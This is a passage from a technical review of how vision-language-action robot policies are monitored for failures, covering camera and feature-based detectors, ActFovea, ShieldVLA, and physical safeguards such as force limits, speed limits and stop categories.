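The checks that need the least computation use only the camera feed. Software can measure each frame's brightness and sharpness, read its timestamp and compare it with the previous frame. These checks detect a black or frozen image but miss a camera that someone has turned by 5 degrees, because its images are still sharp. They also can't show whether a fault affects the policy's performance. In one simulated test, strong noise hardly affected π0.5, so a monitor that stopped the robot for every noisy image would have cut short most of its successful rollouts.

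Other monitors look for unfamiliar features inside the policy. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare the features *f* just before the network's output with their average *μ* over the training data:

*D* = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

The matrix *Σ* describes how the features normally vary. If one feature usually lies within about 0.1 of its average and varies independently of the others, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to *D*.

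A monitor can also check whether the policy's plans are consistent. Running the action head several times from different random numbers shows how much its actions vary, although some of this variation is harmless. Seligmann and colleagues instead compare the unexecuted part of the last action chunk with the start of the new one. SALT, described earlier, trains the policy to stay close to its previous plan, so it could reduce the disagreement between chunks without correcting the plan.

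The last kind of check compares images with joint readings and commanded movements. If the joint readings show 5 centimetres of motion but the gripper hasn't moved in the picture, the picture is probably old, even if its timestamp is new. A monitor called RAPT uses no images and predicts the next joint readings from earlier readings and commands. On four real tasks with π0.5, RAPT scored 0.71 and the full VLA-FAIL monitor scored 0.77 for separating failures from successes, where 1 is perfect. A dirty lens can't corrupt RAPT's input, but this comparison didn't include camera faults.

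### False alarms, missed failures and warning time

A false alarm is an alarm in a rollout that would have succeeded, and a missed failure is a failed rollout without an alarm. Warning time is the time between the alarm and the harm.

Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and would fail 50 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successes produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and misses five failures. About two-thirds of its alarms are false, so an operator may start to ignore them. If the correct alarms come 0.2 seconds before the gripper hits a glass and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the monitor prevents none of the collisions. A monitor that stopped every rollout at the first image would prevent all 50 failures, but the robot would complete no tasks.

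Many monitors compute a new score only when the policy plans a new action chunk. In the real-robot tests in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger et al., 2026), new scores came once a second, so an alarm could come up to a second late.

Most studies time alarms from the start of the rollout, which doesn't show how much warning they give. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) times them from the moment the failure begins. One of its monitors caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, or half a second at LIBERO's usual speed. That is soon enough to stop a robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but too late to save a glass it has already dropped.

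Römer and colleagues set the alarm threshold by recording the highest score in each of 20 successful simulated rollouts per task and choosing a value that about 90% of these scores stay below. This method, a form of conformal prediction, should give false alarms in about 10% of successful rollouts if later rollouts resemble the recorded ones, but rollouts with a greasy lens do not.

### Failure detectors with clean and degraded images

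*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the policy's internal features from successful and failed rollouts. On simulated tasks it wasn't trained on, the network gave a failed rollout a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network adds less than a millisecond per prediction. The paper's main tests cover new tasks, not camera faults.

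Later detectors improve on this. Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train their detector on the part of each rollout before the failure, which increases early detection by up to 30% at the same false-alarm rate. They also calculate limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. On new tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the other methods. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, found that simple readouts of π0.5's internal activations match or beat monitors that run a separate vision-language model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, trained a similar guard to detect unsafe movements and intervene. The guard reduced unsafe movements by up to 59.5% in scenes with hazards placed in the robot's way.

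Römer and colleagues provide the best evidence on degraded images. Their method, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), uses two copies of the policy, trained separately on the same data. As the action head turns noise into a movement, both copies output a direction, *v*₁ and *v*₂, for the same half-finished action. VFD adds up

*τ*/(1 − *τ*) · ‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖²

over several steps, where *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished action). The weight comes from a formula for the difference between the two copies' action distributions. It rises from 0.25 at *τ* = 0.2 to 4 at *τ* = 0.8, so disagreement about a nearly finished movement counts most.

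The test ran SmolVLA on LIBERO-Plus versions of the ten long tasks, with thresholds set on clean images. Each table cell gives the percentage of failures caught, then the percentage of successful rollouts with a false alarm.

| Change | Unfamiliar features (logpZO) | Spread of sampled actions (ACE) | Change between chunks (STAC) | Two copies disagree (VFD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 100 / 69 | 81 / 33 | 63 / 29 | 94 / 34 |
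| Lighting | 100 / 73 | 84 / 32 | 59 / 21 | 94 / 34 |
| Background | 99 / 67 | 76 / 27 | 58 / 22 | 94 / 40 |
| Moved camera | 99 / 68 | 73 / 26 | 72 / 37 | 90 / 46 |

The feature monitor catches nearly every failure because it raises an alarm in most rollouts. It detects changes in the image, but the policy often succeeds despite them. VFD is more selective, but its false-alarm rate still rises from the intended 10% to 34% with degraded images and 46% with a moved camera.

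Those rates are tolerable in this test because SmolVLA failed 63% of its rollouts with degraded images, so most alarms were correct. For the robot that fails 50 tasks in 1,000, the degraded-image rates would mean 47 correct alarms and 323 false ones. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects on the table, VFD caught 60% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successes. It also added 89 milliseconds to a planning time of 170 milliseconds.

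Comparing two copies of a policy will probably fail to detect frozen images, because both copies may well choose the same wrong movement. None of these tests included frozen images.

Combining monitors can catch more kinds of failure, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that it may also add false alarms. Two monitors that each raise false alarms in 10% of successful runs could together raise them in up to 20%. VLA-FAIL carries this risk because it raises an alarm if either of its two scores is too high. Seligmann and colleagues say that robots near people can't rely on VLA-FAIL alone, partly because it can miss a policy that is consistently wrong.

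### ActFovea: checking the picture against the arm

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, use the mismatch between images and movement to decide whether a robot can continue. Their system works around an unchanged policy:

1. From the joint readings and recent actions, it calculates where the gripper should be and where it is heading. It projects both into each camera image, which gives a disc around the expected contact point and a corridor along the expected path.
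2. It locates the gripper in the actual image and checks whether its position, direction and speed fit the prediction. It also looks for old timestamps and repeated frames, then combines everything into a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. The pattern of mismatches indicates the type of fault. A gripper that trails behind its predicted position suggests a delay, for example.
4. If the fault seems repairable, the system prepares alternative images. It may soften everything outside the disc and corridor, shift a late image towards the gripper's predicted position, or remove a pattern laid over the picture.
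5. The policy plans from one or more of these images. The system scores each plan for direction, size and smoothness, and the robot executes the chosen one, sometimes more slowly or for fewer steps.
6. If the image stays frozen, the system gives up on the task and stops the arm. It may first make one small movement backwards.

Removing an overlay is simple arithmetic. If a pattern *Q* covers the clean image *X* with opacity *α*, the camera delivers *P* = (1 − *α*)*X* + *αQ*, so

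*X* = (*P* − *αQ*) / (1 − *α*)

With *α* = 0.4, a pattern value of 200 turns a clean pixel of 100 into 140, and the formula recovers the clean value as (140 − 80)/0.6 = 100. The system estimates *Q* and *α* from the last clean image, so the rollout has to start with a clean camera. The formula could remove a faint smear but not a lump of mud, because an opaque pattern has *α* = 1, which makes the formula divide by zero.

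Yu and colleagues tested π0 on all 40 LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 rollouts per condition. The delay condition kept images three frames behind the joint readings, and the drift condition gradually altered the planned actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Fault | π0 without fault | π0 with fault | With ActFovea | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local overlay | 93.0 | 49.3 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
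| Delayed images | 92.6 | 76.2 | 86.0 | 59.8 |
| Drifting actions | 92.7 | 83.1 | 90.1 | 73.1 |

When the images froze, ActFovea stopped the robot in time in all 2,000 rollouts, after an average of two more actions. Without the stopping step, the robot executed 259 actions after the system had detected the fault. The success rate without faults didn't drop, so false alarms can't have stopped many rollouts that would have succeeded.

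Simpler rules worked well only against some faults. Replanning more frequently achieved 89.9% success with drifting actions, almost the same as ActFovea, but only 32.4% with the overlay. Pausing whenever the images were old reduced success with delayed images to zero, because the delay never ended. Parts of ActFovea can also do harm on their own. Without its alternative images, ActFovea achieved 16.0% success with the overlay, compared with 49.3% for the unprotected policy.

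The results come from a simulator where the overlay was a fixed checker pattern, which is more regular than real dirt. The system also has a specific repair for that type of fault. Knocking the camera will also make the predicted gripper position wrong in every image, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the system would then repair, stop or carry on.

### ShieldVLA and SafeVLA: safety learned in training

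A monitor that detects danger only when the robot is already too close to avoid it is of little use. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, therefore train a second network, called a critic, to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. Let *ℓ* be a safety margin that is positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. Leaving out a discount for later events, the critic estimates

*V* = the lowest *ℓ* from now on, if the robot acts as safely as it can

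A robot moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 50 centimetres to stop. When the robot is 30 centimetres from a wall, *ℓ* is still positive, but *V* is negative because the robot can no longer avoid the wall. The training labels come from a vision-language model that rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

During training, in situations where the critic estimates that the robot can stay safe, the policy learns only to complete the task. In all others, it learns only to move towards safety. SafeVLA, an earlier method, subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour in every situation, which can make a policy too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others.

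In use, the finished ShieldVLA policy runs without the critic, and no separate recovery policy takes over. The next table gives the average safety cost per rollout (lower is better) for a small wheeled robot and for a mobile robot with an arm, which either drove to a place or fetched an object.

| Images | Wheeled robot: SafeVLA / ShieldVLA | Driving to a place: SafeVLA / ShieldVLA | Fetching: SafeVLA / ShieldVLA |
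|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14.6 / 6.9 | 1.82 / 1.44 | 8.98 / 5.50 |
| New colours | 22.6 / 7.8 | 3.42 / 1.17 | 15.1 / 6.20 |
| New lighting | 22.7 / 5.7 | 2.33 / 0.91 | 8.33 / 6.33 |
| Both | 22.7 / 10.7 | 3.27 / 0.77 | 12.66 / 7.18 |

ShieldVLA has the lower cost throughout, and on the driving task its cost even falls when the images change. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to the critic's estimates becoming more pessimistic with unfamiliar images, which makes the switch to recovery happen earlier. That can't have happened in this test, because the critic has no influence on the finished policy. The policy may have learned cautious movements that it also makes in unfamiliar scenes, but the experiment doesn't show this. The experiment also didn't include blur, noise or missing images.

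A filter that corrects the policy's actions while the robot runs can improve safety but reduce task success. On the driving task with unaltered images, the VisionCBF filter had a safety cost of 1.22, slightly below ShieldVLA's 1.44, but the robot succeeded in 24% of rollouts, compared with 68% for ShieldVLA.

### Safeguards that don't use the policy's cameras

All the learned methods above can fail, so a robot near people also needs protection that works no matter how wrong the image is, such as a force limit. The arm described earlier pressed with 80 N because its commanded position was 4 centimetres below the surface. If the controller keeps the commanded position within 2 centimetres of the measured one, the same arm can press with at most 40 N once it has come to rest.

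A speed limit shortens the stopping distance. If an arm moves at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, it travels

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs about 4 centimetres to stop when moving at 0.25 metres per second, and about 30 centimetres at 1 metre per second.

Separate sensors, such as laser scanners and light curtains, can stop the robot when someone approaches. Machine-safety calculations commonly use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The faster arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, during which the person covers 0.8 metres, so the scanner must trigger while the person is still at least 1.1 metres from the arm's reach. For the slower arm, 0.36 metres is enough. Designers add a margin for measurement errors.

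Speed and force limits count as safeguards only if they are certified safety functions. Sensors can also miss part of a person. For example, a scanner that sweeps a plane near the floor detects legs but not a forearm reaching across the table. An emergency stop button covers more situations, but it depends on someone reacting quickly enough to press it.

### When stopping is dangerous

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Categories 1 and 2 both bring the machine to a controlled stop, but Category 1 then cuts the power, while Category 2 leaves it on.

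If a robot stops while holding something, cutting the power may open some grippers and drop the load, and an arm without working brakes would sink. Staying powered keeps the grip, but it also keeps the arm's pose, so an arm that freezes while tilting a kettle goes on pouring. ActFovea keeps the last gripper command when it stops, which helps the robot hold on to a mug but would also keep the gripper closed on a trapped finger.

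Moving the arm back the way it came is often a better response, because it has just passed through that space and can retrace the path from joint readings. This also relieves pressure on anything the arm is pushing against. But someone may have reached into the space in the meantime, so the arm has to retreat slowly and with limited force.

A humanoid can't simply stop in mid-step, because it needs active control to stay upright. If its joints lock while it stands on one foot, it tips over roughly like a pole balanced on end. Its lean after *t* seconds is about

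*θ* = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/√(*h*/*g*))

where *θ*₀ is the initial lean, *h* the height of its centre of mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With *h* = 0.9 metres, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 14 degrees in one second. Cutting the power can be worse, since the legs may fold.

A humanoid's balance controller has to keep running after the VLA policy has stopped. It can do this without cameras, using joint readings and motion sensors, at least on level ground. To stop safely, the robot has to finish its step, put both feet down, lower any load and perhaps crouch. That takes seconds, so a humanoid needs a much earlier warning than an arm bolted to a table.
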